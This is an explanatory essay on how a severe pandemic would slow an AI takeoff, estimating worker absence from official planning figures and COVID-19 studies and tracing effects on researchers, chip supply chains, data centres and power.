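# How a severe pandemic would affect an AI takeoff

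## What AI progress needs from people, factories and freight

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems contribute enough to AI development that progress accelerates. Forecasters usually assume that researchers keep working, chips keep arriving and builders keep putting up data centres to house the chips. A severe pandemic would disrupt all three at once, some for weeks and others for years. The length of the delay to a takeoff would depend mostly on how quickly each one recovered.

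Research labour is the work of designing, running and judging AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute is the computing power developers use to train models and run experiments, rather than to serve customers. AI systems that do research also need computing power for inference, which means running a finished model, so a shortage of chips would reduce the supply of research labour.

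### The feedback loop and what slows it

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the two-part loop behind a takeoff in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. They call the extreme outcome, in which years of advances arrive within months or less, an "intelligence explosion", but a takeoff can be much gentler.

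Older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better chip-design software. AI may differ in how much of the work the machines take over. As AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger part of the process that produces the next one.

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, but AI systems could eventually do the work of millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This would require AI systems that match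 human experts at today's running costs, which don't exist yet. Chan and colleagues also write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth of today's human researchers. An epidemic wave that kept, say, a fifth of them in bed would be a smaller, temporary version of that loss.

Several frictions slow the loop, and a pandemic would make some of them worse. Diminishing returns are the best studied. As researchers use up the easy ideas, the same rate of progress takes more work. Economists use *r* for the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and fades when *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. With the averaged estimates, each doubling of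 software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months.

That calculation does not account for shortages of compute or data, and its estimates of *r* are very uncertain, with the 90% interval reaching below 1 in two of the three subfields. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to ideas may have come from chips. If so, *r* would be lower when compute stops growing, as it would if a pandemic stopped chip deliveries to the labs.

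The need for compute also slows AI progress, because researchers have to test ideas by running experiments. Software alone might drive an explosion if small experiments predict well enough what works at large scale, but the limited data suggest that it cannot if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Limits on training data vary by field. Human text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028, but in mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. In biology, they may have to rely on slower feedback from real-world experiments, and a lockdown can close the laboratories that run them.

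Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. Illness among the people who do them would slow progress the most, but nobody has good data on which tasks these are. Other processes, such as large training runs, take time. A run can last three months or more, and longer if something breaks and nobody is available to fix it.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say they think the loop is not yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power from outside. In their rough calibration, that would take a 15% rise in research productivity for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability from the research institute Epoch AI. They put the actual rise since early 2025 at about 9% per point, and even that estimate relies on a fourfold speed-up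 reported by Anthropic's own staff, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. They also find that the return has been increasing, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. If a pandemic began in the next year or so, much of AI progress would probably still depend on people and chips from outside the loop, so losing them would slow it.

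### From an idea to a power station

Suppose a team at a leading company thinks of a cheaper way to train a model. They discuss the idea, have AI agents write most of the code, and then judge the results themselves. They can do this from home as long as the networks keep working. If one of them falls ill, agents can take over some of that person's tasks the same day if the company has spare inference capacity, but replacing the person's judgement takes longer.

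The team also needs research compute, mostly for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Staff can manage both kinds of work remotely, but technicians must be on site to replace failed parts and maintain the cooling. A company short of compute can move capacity from customers to research within days. Its existing chips also stay useful for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

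If the method works, the company will want to train a larger model with it, which takes new accelerators (chips for AI computation, such as GPUs). Nvidia, Google and a few other companies design them, and design engineers can work from home, but almost nobody else in the supply chain can. TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading chips in its fabs, the factories that build circuits on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC then joins to the processor in a step called packaging. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines the fabs need.

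Epoch AI stresses that output grows only as fast as the slowest link in this chain, and there is little spare capacity. By its count, the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so they could not make up a loss by outbidding other buyers. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 summary by the International Energy Agency, forecasts a memory shortage through at least the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a factory closure in 2027 would mean losing far more computing power than one of the same length in 2025. Freight also matters, because 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, an ocean away from the fabs.

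The accelerators then need a building. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025 and takes about two years to build. Other large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster faster, in 122 days. Epoch AI assumes that getting from a finished roof to a working data centre takes 150 days of interior work, rack installation and networking. People do this work indoors alongside others, and an outbreak at that point would delay the use of machines that the owner may already have bought.

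Power takes the longest to secure. Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026), a consultancy report, gives lead times (from order to use) of more than 160 weeks for transformers. It also reports that manufacturers have committed their gas turbine output for the next three years, and that grid connections take five to seven years in key markets. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the International Energy Agency's findings, lists lead times of five years for turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. The turbine figures differ, perhaps because the first is how far ahead output is committed and the second is how long delivery takes. Grid connection queues overstate how much developers will build. In Texas, large users had requested over 230 gigawatts of connections by January 2026, compared with a record peak demand of 85 gigawatts, and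 the IEA (2026) expects only a limited share of such projects to go ahead.

Queues are so long that a buyer who receives a transformer in 2027 probably ordered it in 2024. A pandemic would not affect the order, but it could still disrupt the factory, the port and the installation crew. A late transformer doesn't delay a site any further if the site's chips arrive even later, so adding up the separate delays would greatly overstate the total.

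Robots also require ordinary manufacturing, with motors, sensors, assembly lines, and people to test the machines in person. Engineers can write the control software at home, but they must do most of their other work on site.

The table groups these inputs into rough classes. The times for hiring, new fabs and robot factories are judgements, and the other times follow from the figures above.

| Input | Can people do the work from home? | Time to replace a loss |
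|---|---|---|
| Research labour, by people | Almost all of it | Months to hire, years to train |
| Research labour, by AI systems | Yes, apart from upkeep of the data centre | Days, if inference capacity is free |
| Research compute on existing chips | Yes, apart from repairs | Days by taking capacity from customers; months or years by buying chips |
| New accelerators | Design only | Months for lost output, years for a new fab |
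| Data centres | Planning only | Months for the interior, one to four years for a new site |
| Power | Planning only | Two to seven years for new equipment or a grid connection |
| Construction crews and robots | Robot software only | Months for crews, years for robot factories |

### Takeoffs with and without new hardware

A software-driven takeoff is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from better algorithms, data and methods on existing chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this kind because developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. A pandemic would affect a software-driven takeoff through its effects on researchers and on the small crews who keep data centres and power stations running. Once AI systems do nearly all of the research, the crews matter more than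 the researchers. Closing every fab in Taiwan for two months would have little effect on such a takeoff at first.

If experiments have to keep growing, a pandemic would affect AI progress later. Progress would soon depend on new accelerators, so the exposure would shift to fabs, packaging plants and freight. A closed fab does not affect a lab until servers fail to arrive, which may be after the worst of the outbreak. Catching up would take even longer because the plants were already running at full capacity.

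A takeoff that also needs robots and factories is the most exposed to a pandemic, because it depends on most of what a lockdown stops. For instance, AI systems might have to automate chip production before progress can speed up further. Such a takeoff would probably take longer, though, so a few lost months would be a smaller share of it.

COVID-19 is the one recent test of these differences. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020 and later estimated about 15 million excess deaths over 2020 and 2021. World output fell by roughly 3% in 2020 and the volume of goods trade by about 5%, but trade had more than recovered a year later. Office staff in rich countries moved home within weeks, and video calls, online shopping and cloud services boomed. Physical supply did worse. Container rates rose several-fold, ships queued outside ports, carmakers ran short of chips, and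 lockdowns continued in China until late 2022. AI research continued. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough in predicting protein structures that autumn. This is only limited reassurance, because the virus killed mainly old people, few of whom work in labs or chip factories, and the AI models of 2020 needed a tiny fraction of the chips used today.

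### The order of the estimate

The delay to estimate is how much later, in calendar time, a given level of AI capability arrives because of the pandemic. The absence rate needs to be estimated early because later steps reuse it. This rate is the share of a workforce not at work because of illness, care duties, quarantine, fear or death.

1. Specify the pandemic: how many people fall ill and die, at what ages, for how long, and what governments close. Three illustrative cases of rising severity serve for this, a COVID-like, a 1918-like and an essential-services scenario.
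2. Convert the absence rate among researchers into lost human research work, allowing for work from home.
3. Adjust for the research that AI systems already do, and for how much more they could take on.
4. Estimate how late new accelerators would arrive.
5. Do the same for data centres, their power supply and robots, counting only the input that arrives last at each site.
6. Estimate the change in demand for computing and in investment. People at home use more digital services, while a recession can scare off the lenders who pay for construction.
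7. Combine the losses into a delay in months, with an equation of progress that allows for overlap between them.
8. Compare the result with published takeoff forecasts, and go back to the inputs if it implies something that no forecaster would accept.

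## Specifying the pandemic

The influenza pandemic of 1968 killed about 34,000 people in the United States. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 500,000, out of a population half the size, and an unusually large share of them were between 15 and 35 years old. Both death tolls come from the US Congressional Budget Office's *A Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2005, corrected 2006). An estimate for "a pandemic" in general would have to cover both events, so it would be of little use. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* recommends that governments stop relying on a single worst-case scenario and assess a wider range.

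For AI development, five things need numbers:

- **Deaths by age.** Most people with influenza return to work within ten days, but a company that loses an engineer has to find and train another.
- **The absence rate of on-site workers,** who can't take their work home, both in the worst weeks and on average. A plant may have to stop a production line in the worst weeks, while the average determines how much it makes in a year.
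- **The number and length of waves,** which determine whether a plant has time to catch up.
- **Border closures.** These keep out the specialists who install and repair machines, and they can last much longer than the worst of the illness. Taiwan made arriving travellers quarantine until October 2022.
- **Who is allowed to work.** A stay-at-home order can keep healthy people away from a site that has plenty for them to do.

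### Official absence figures

One of the highest planning figures for peak worker absence is 40%, from the U.S. Government's (2006) implementation plan for its influenza strategy. Its planners assumed that illness, care for relatives and fear could keep that many workers away in the peak weeks of a severe local outbreak, with lower rates before and after. Each local outbreak would last six to eight weeks. A British government paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) puts peak absence at 20% to 40%. The secretariat of SAGE, the UK's scientific advisory group for emergencies, used 17% to 20% in *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020). A few weeks later, its planning figure for COVID-19 was 21%, excluding absences caused by school closures and healthy people staying home out of worry.

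The averages are much lower. The SAGE secretariat expected half the workforce to need time off at some stage of an influenza pandemic, for about a week and a half each. That comes to less than 2% of a year's work. The Congressional Budget Office assumed, in a severe case modelled on 1918, that 30% of workers fall ill, 2.5% of those die, and the survivors miss three weeks each. It counted the dead as absent for a full year, so the share of the year's work lost is

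0.30 × (0.975 × 3/52 + 0.025 × 1) ≈ 2.4%.

The three weeks include time spent caring for others or staying away out of fear. In the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), a worst-case influenza pandemic causes the loss of 95 million working days over two years, or about three days for each British worker.

These are assumptions, and measurements are scarcer. Personnel Today's *DoH warns absence rates may double if bird flu hits the UK* reports that between 12% and 19% of Liverpool's nurses were absent in the first four weeks of the 1957 pandemic, and that one hospital was missing nearly a third of its staff. That pandemic was mild, but nurses meet far more sick people than chip workers do. During COVID-19, Britain's Office for National Statistics recorded a sickness absence rate of only 1.8% in 2020, slightly below the year before. Many people were on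 furlough or working from home, so the statistic doesn't capture most of the disruption to on-site work.

### Illness, fear and restriction

Illness alone cannot keep absence from work at the higher planning figures for more than a few weeks. The US planners expected 20% of working adults to fall ill during a local outbreak. If each of them misses a week and a half of an eight-week outbreak, illness removes about 4% of working time. An average absence of 25% would have to come mostly from care duties, fear and government orders.

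COVID-19 fits this pattern. The International Labour Organization estimated that people worldwide worked 8.8% fewer hours in 2020 than at the rate of late 2019, a loss equal to 255 million full-time jobs. The 15 million excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 would have removed less than 0.5% of the world's workers even if everyone who died had been working. If half of all workers had each missed two weeks through illness, that would have removed another 2% of a year's work. Restrictions and people's own efforts to avoid infection must account for most of the rest. But much of the loss was in restaurants, hotels and shops that lacked customers, so 8.8% is not an estimate of absence in chip plants.

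Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tried to separate the effect of fear from the effect of legal restrictions in the United States. They used mobile phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses, and compared places in the same commuting zone that had different rules. Visits fell by about 60%, of which legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points. People began staying away before the orders took effect, and they stayed away more where more people had died of COVID-19. They also switched from busy shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly.

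This is good evidence about customers but weaker evidence about workers, because someone who avoids a restaurant saves money, while a technician who avoids a shift may lose pay or a job. Orders probably explain a larger share of the absence from building sites and factories than of the fall in shopping.

Fear could matter much more with a more lethal disease. In one of the UK Health Security Agency's scenarios, an avian influenza outbreak causes only 2,000 human cases in six months, but 500 of those people die, and people avoid work out of anxiety. The Congressional Budget Office also warned that people might react out of proportion to the danger, and that this might become obvious only afterwards.

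The three causes also end at different times. Illness declines as the wave passes, and restrictions end when a government lifts them, but fear can last as long as people expect to catch the disease. An employer can reduce fear with protective equipment, better ventilation or higher pay, but an exemption from a stay-at-home order does not reduce it.

### Essential-worker lists

When American states began ordering people to stay at home in March 2020, they had to decide who could still go to work. On 19 March, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list they could use as a model, in its *Guidance on the Essential Critical Infrastructure Workforce* (2020). The list was advisory, but many state and local orders incorporated or referred to it, as the lawyer Sarah Biser noted in an alert on JD Supra.

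The list covered much of the AI supply chain. From the start, it included data centre operators and the engineers who maintain the centres' power and cooling. Chipmaking came under critical manufacturing, and later versions named semiconductors. The status of construction was less clear. CISA listed people who build infrastructure for cloud computing, but had to clarify in a third version, on 17 April, how far other building work counted. By then, some places had made their own rules, including Boston, which had halted most construction in mid-March.

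People who are allowed to work may still stay home. CISA acknowledged in version 3.1 of its guidance that some essential workers would be unable to do their jobs for health reasons. By August, CISA had shifted the emphasis in version 4 from getting workers to their workplaces to protecting them there. A forecaster can therefore use the lists to lower an estimate of absence caused by restrictions, but not of absence caused by illness or fear. The American list also had no force in Taiwan or South Korea, where local authorities decided on exemptions for particular chip plants.

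In a worse pandemic, governments might be less generous. If electricity ran short, hospitals and water pumps would probably get power before a cluster that trains AI models.

### Three illustrative pandemics

The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts, and have no probabilities attached. The absence rates are on top of normal sickness and holidays. "Work lost" is absence averaged over a full year, not counting deaths.

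| | COVID-like | 1918-like | Essential-services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people of working age | About 0.1% | About 1%, with more among young adults | About 2% |
| Average on-site absence | 5% for a year | 25% in each of three eight-week waves | 60% for three months |
| Absence in the worst weeks | About 20% | About 40% | Above 60% |
| On-site work lost in the year | 5% | 12% | 15% |
| Borders | Tight limits for two years | Tight limits for a year | Nearly closed for three months, then tight limits |
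| Permission to work | Most AI supply-chain sites exempt | Most AI supply-chain sites exempt | Exemptions make little difference |
| Power and freight | Power reliable, freight slow | Power reliable, freight badly delayed | Both unreliable |

**COVID-like.** The 5% average is more than twice what official planners expect from illness and care alone. The rest is an allowance for quarantine, school closures and temporary site closures, which were common during COVID-19 but which the British planning figures largely omit. The long border limits also depart from the plans. In February 2020, the SAGE secretariat still described border controls as largely ineffective against pandemic influenza, but many governments closed their borders within weeks.

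**1918-like.** The 25% average absence follows from the US planning figure. If absence rises steadily from 10% to 40% over four weeks and then falls back at the same rate, it averages 25%. Three such waves, about three months apart, fit into a year. The deaths follow the Congressional Budget Office's severe case, in which about 0.75% of the population dies. In 1918, nearly half of the dead were between 20 and 40, according to the influenza researchers Jeffery Taubenberger and David Morens. If that age group is 30% of the population, about 1.2% of the group would die.

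This scenario is harsh even by the standards of 1918. It removes about five times as much work as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed. The CBO's 2006 update also describes a study by Steven James and Timothy Sargent of Canada's finance department, which used monthly production data to estimate that the 1918 pandemic reduced American output that year by only about 0.5%. Absence could be higher today because more households have two working parents, so school closures would keep more people at home, and because news of deaths travels faster. But doctors now have antibiotics and antiviral drugs, which would save many people who would have died in 1918. Someone who finds the history more persuasive than the planning figures could reasonably halve the absence rate.

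*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which essential services break down because people justifiably fear a lethal and very contagious disease. It argues that societies will collapse if too many essential workers die or refuse to work. The scenario here stops well short of collapse, because 40% of on-site workers still turn up and services recover after three months. The disease kills only 2% of the population because most people avoid infection by staying at home, but it kills a much larger share of those who catch it.

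The 60% is a guess, since no modern economy has lost that much of its on-site workforce at once. The assumption that power would fail is easier to support. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) warns that a national power cut can quickly disrupt water, communications and transport. The loss of power also makes this scenario much worse for AI than you would expect from its 15% of lost work. In the other two scenarios, researchers can work from home and AI systems keep running in data centres, but neither can continue without reliable power.

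Preparation could make such a breakdown less likely. In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), the research group ALLFED warns that stockpiles and factories would probably not supply enough protective equipment for vital workers. It proposes changes to shifts and ventilation, safe housing at the workplace, and back-up plans for meeting basic needs if infrastructure fails. On-site housing would be much more practical for a data centre or power station, which needs only a small crew, than for a construction project with thousands of workers.

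### Vaccines and the length of the pandemic

A vaccine can end the absence early, so it matters how much faster AI could deliver one. COVID-19 suggests that there is little time to save in design, which took about two days out of more than eleven months. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine sequence by 13 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, the main trial began on 27 July, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

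That speed depended on years of earlier research into coronaviruses, which had shown scientists which protein to target. AI could save much more time with an unfamiliar virus, where choosing a target might otherwise take months or years. It could also help find treatments among existing drugs, plan trials and prepare regulatory documents. Some diseases would remain hard to tackle, however. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades, as the UK government's pandemic strategy points out (*Introduction and principles (UK wide)*, 2026).

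Trials take time because immunity takes weeks to develop, side effects take time to appear, and researchers must wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. In Moderna's main trial, volunteers received two doses of vaccine or placebo four weeks apart, and the first analysis used 95 cases of COVID-19. AI could help researchers choose trial sites where infections are about to rise, and a worse epidemic would produce cases sooner, but researchers would still have to wait for immunity and side effects.

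Making vaccines also requires factories, raw materials, glass vials and workers. In 2006, the Congressional Budget Office reported that a pandemic influenza vaccine grown in eggs would take at least six months to produce, and that American factories could supply only about 3% of the population. It also reported that a new factory using cell cultures might take four years to build. Newer mRNA vaccines are much quicker to make, but it took until the autumn of 2021, long after the first approvals, for half the world's people to receive a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

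British planners already assume faster vaccine development than in 2020. In the UK Health Security Agency's coronavirus scenario, developers take about three months to produce an effective vaccine and begin the rollout, and cases fall significantly after six months. If AI helped every country do the same, absence from work in the COVID-like scenario might last for six months instead of twelve, which would halve the lost work to 2.5% of a year. In the 1918-like scenario, the vaccine would come too late for the first wave but might prevent the third, which would reduce the loss from 12% to about 8%. A faster vaccine would do little in the essential-services scenario, because the worst three months would be over before most people had a dose. The breakdown in services would also delay the vaccine, because vaccine plants need power, freight and workers.

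### Common errors

The UK government's strategy stresses that no two pandemics are identical and that the most vulnerable groups differ each time. COVID-19 mostly killed older people, left the power supply intact and brought unusually long restrictions. People who lived through it tend to treat it as the typical pandemic, but a forecaster who does so will probably overestimate the disruption from a pandemic like that of 1968 and underestimate the permanent loss of staff from one like that of 1918.

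Another error is to use a peak absence rate as an average. *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions*, a March 2020 paper by the SAGE secretariat, describes an unmitigated epidemic in which about half the population develops symptoms and the two worst weeks together contain about 36% of all cases. If each sick worker stays away for two weeks, about 18% of the workforce is absent at the peak, close to the official peak figure of 21%. Over a full year, the same illness removes only about 2% of the work, so applying the 21% to the whole year would overstate the loss roughly tenfold.

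Averages can also mislead, especially for small teams. Suppose a data centre needs at least eight of its ten technicians. Even if absence averages only 2%, on a day when the rate is 21% there is about a 35% chance that three or more are away, and a higher chance if they infect one another. Accordingly, UK government guidance for employers advises large organisations to plan for up to 15% extra absence over the two or three peak weeks, but those with small critical teams to plan for 30%.

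## Estimating the loss of human research work

Using absence rates for on-site workers would overestimate how much work most researchers lose, because they can often work from home. A better estimate starts with the hours researchers lose, then adjusts for lower output per hour and for people who die, stay ill for years or can't take up a job because of a closed border.

### Working hours

*Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2020) reports the earliest large survey of scientists' work during the pandemic, taken in mid-April 2020. It analyses replies from 4,535 principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects, in the United States and Europe. Their average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4, or by 11.3%. Research hours fell by 24.4% but teaching hours by only 1.9%, probably because teaching could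 not be postponed. Of these scientists, 55% worked fewer hours than before, 27% worked the same hours and 18% worked more.

In January 2021, some of the same researchers sent the survey to a fresh sample. *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) combines the two rounds, with 6,982 respondents, 2,447 of them from January. Its preprint, *Loss of New Ideas* (2021), puts the loss of working time at 13.8% in April 2020 and 4.3% in January 2021, so most of the lost time had returned. The April figure is higher than the 11.3% above, although both represent about seven hours, because Gao and colleagues start from a working week about ten hours shorter. If the loss shrank steadily between the two surveys, it averaged about 9% over the first year.

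For AI companies, the fall in total hours is a better guide than the fall in research hours, because their researchers don't have to move lectures online. Losses also varied by as much as fourfold between fields. Myers and colleagues found that biochemists, biologists and chemists lost 30% to 40% of their research time, while computer scientists, mathematicians and economists were among those who lost the least. This suggests a loss of perhaps 10% for computer scientists in April 2020, less than half the average. Scaling the 9% down in the same proportion gives about 4% for the year.

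Having a young child made a bigger difference than age, tenure or a closed campus. Scientists with a child under five lost about 16 percentage points more of their research time than similar colleagues without one. Women lost about 4 points more than men after Myers and colleagues adjusted for children and field. About 19% of respondents had a child under five, so that group's extra loss alone cut the sample's total research time by about 3%. An AI company can make the same calculation from its staff records. The loss would be larger in a pandemic dangerous to children, because schools would stay closed longer and parents would be slower to send children back.

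These surveys probably overstate the average loss. Only about 1.6% of the scientists who received the April invitation replied, and women and parents, who reported the largest losses, were overrepresented compared with a national survey of American researchers. Myers and colleagues also excluded the few respondents who worked for companies, so nobody in the sample had an AI company's equipment or support. Junior researchers are missing as well. *The pandemic and changes in early career researchers' career prospects* covers 797 of them, of whom 42% spent less time on research than before and 30% spent more. Only 22% of the mathematicians spent less, but the sample included just 27 of them.

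### New projects

Scientists went back to their old hours more quickly than they went back to starting new work. In the January 2021 survey, Gao and colleagues asked how many projects each scientist had begun in 2019 and in 2020. The share who had begun none rose from about 9% to about 27%. The third of scientists who had worked on COVID-19 reported almost no change. The others started 36.2% fewer projects on average, a loss of about one project each when three was normal. (A passage in the preprint's supplement gives 57%, but its main text and the published paper both give 36%.)

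Most of this loss did not show up in publication counts. Scientists who did not work on COVID-19 published 9% fewer papers in 2020 and submitted 15% fewer, while the total number of papers worldwide went up. A paper usually reports a project that began some years earlier, so a gap in new projects takes time to reach the journals. Gao and colleagues suggest that scientists stuck at home also wrote up old data, revived abandoned projects and submitted drafts sooner than they otherwise would have. All of these raise the number of papers even as the supply of new work shrinks.

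Gao and colleagues looked for an earlier sign of the loss in about 9.5 million articles and preprints. In papers on subjects other than COVID-19, the share of co-authors who had never published together before fell by about 5% in 2020, and the decline was larger in preprints from the second half of the year. The loss of new projects was similar across fields after they adjusted for who worked in each. Laboratory closures can't explain that similarity, because some fields, such as economics, don't need laboratories. They suspect causes that affected all researchers, such as stress and the lack of chance meetings, though their data show only correlations.

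The 36% does not measure lost research output. Scientists presumably put off the projects they valued least, and many of those projects may have just started a year late. The survey also let each scientist decide what counted as a project. The finding still matters for AI companies, where projects often last weeks or months. A shortage of new projects would affect such a company's results within the year, though the company could also make up the shortage sooner.

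### Working from home

AI researchers can do nearly all of their work from home, except work with robots, so the more useful evidence comes from software and technology companies. Several of these companies kept detailed records of their staff before and after their offices closed.

The best measure of output comes from HCL Technologies, a large Indian IT company that sent its staff home in March 2020. Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022), in *Work from Home & Productivity*, followed 10,384 of its employees for 17 months. Software on each computer recorded when people were actively working, and managers set each person a monthly target, such as the number of pieces of code to finish to the client's standards. At home, people worked 1.6 to 2.1 hours more per day, but their output fell by about 0.5% of the target. Gibbs and colleagues estimate that output per hour fell by 8% to 19%.

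The small fall in output at HCL may understate the loss among researchers. Most HCL employees hit exactly 100% of their target in a normal month, so they seem to have worked until they met it. A researcher with no monthly target might just get less done. HCL employees also spent more time in large meetings, had fewer uninterrupted blocks of two hours or more, and had less one-to-one time with their managers. The newest employees lost the most output, and output per hour fell more for parents than for other staff.

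Ideas are closer than finished tasks to what a research company needs. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Andrews, 2022), written for Stanford's business school, describes two experiments by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav that compared how many ideas people produced in person and by video. In the laboratory experiment, 602 people were randomly assigned to meet in pairs, either in the same room or by video, and think of new uses for frisbees and bubble wrap (Scientific American, *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*). Pairs in the same room produced 15% to 20% more ideas. Brucks and Levav then repeated the test with 1,490 engineers at a multinational company, who were proposing real products, and pairs who met in person had about 15% more ideas. But the pairs on video were at least as good at picking their best idea.

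That last result is good news for AI companies because their researchers already have more ideas than they have computing power to test, so choosing the right ideas matters more than having more of them. A 15% cut in raw ideas would probably reduce such a company's progress by much less than 15%.

Results from HCL's suggestion scheme are less encouraging. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2024), a later study of more than 48,000 employees, found that people at home submitted as many ideas as before, but the chance that a client rated an idea highly fell by about 18 percentage points. When the company moved to a mixture of home and office work, the number of ideas fell by 22%, most sharply in teams whose members came in on different days. However, the average employee submitted an idea only about once in nine years, so submitting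 ideas was a minor part of the job, and the results are weak evidence about people whose whole job is research.

Remote work also changes who talks to whom. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues studied about 61,000 Microsoft employees in the United States between December 2019 and June 2020 (sample described in Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*). Some of these employees had worked from home before the pandemic, so any change in their behaviour after March 2020 had to come from something other than the move home, such as closed schools or stress. Yang and colleagues subtracted that change from the change among employees who had just left the office, and treated the remainder as the effect of remote work.

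Yang and colleagues found that remote work cut the share of collaboration time that people spent with contacts in other groups by about 25%. People also gained fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. This could plausibly have led to the missing projects that Gao and colleagues found, since new work often begins with a conversation outside the team. However, Yang and colleagues did not measure output, so we can't estimate lost research from the 25% figure.

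Junior staff who work apart from their colleagues also lose feedback, and this loss takes longer to notice. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024. They compared teams that sat together with teams already spread across different sites, both when the offices closed in 2020 and when staff had to return in 2022 and 2023. Sitting near teammates increased the feedback engineers received on their code by 18.3% and improved the code's quality, mostly for younger and newer engineers. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reports that the advantage in feedback largely disappeared once everyone was at home.

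Experienced engineers, by contrast, wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, presumably because they spent time helping them. Closing an office could so raise a company's output for a few months, while senior staff work undisturbed, and reduce it later, when junior staff have learned less. The early gain could matter more for a takeoff that might be only a year or two away.

### Forced and chosen remote work

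*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial with 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company in 2021 and 2022. Employees who could work partly from home were more satisfied and a third less likely to quit than those who could not, and their performance did not suffer.

This trial is a poor guide to a lockdown. The employees had volunteered for hybrid work, the company was otherwise running normally, and they still spent part of the week in an open office, where they could hold their meetings. In a severe pandemic everyone goes home at once, including people with no spare room, and many have children to teach and sick relatives to look after. Estimates of lost work based on voluntary hybrid work will therefore be too low.

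It is harder to say how much of the damage at HCL came from the pandemic itself. Gibbs and colleagues blame remote work, because hours and productivity changed as soon as employees went home and then didn't change with infections or the easing of lockdown. But all the employees went home at the same time, so the researchers had no office group for comparison. Yang and colleagues, who did have a comparison group, concluded that the pandemic, rather than remote work, explained the extra meetings many people complained of.

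Some of the losses of 2020 would be smaller in another pandemic because companies now have the equipment and habits for remote work, and many have staff who rarely visit an office. Security restrictions could increase losses, however. If a company lets people handle its most valuable models or code only inside its own buildings, those people count as on-site workers and would have the same absence rate as workers at a chip plant.

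### AI research in 2020 and 2021

AI's own record gives a rough check. Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021) summarises the AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field. Investment in AI companies grew by 40% in 2020, compared with about 12% the year before. Across 14 countries, the rate of AI hiring was on average 2.2 times its 2016 level. American job postings for AI work fell from about 325,000 to about 300,000, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson attributed to a more mature market there. The hiring comparison with 2016 is weak evidence about the pandemic year alone, and the investment figure partly reflects drug discovery, which attracted $13.8 billion.

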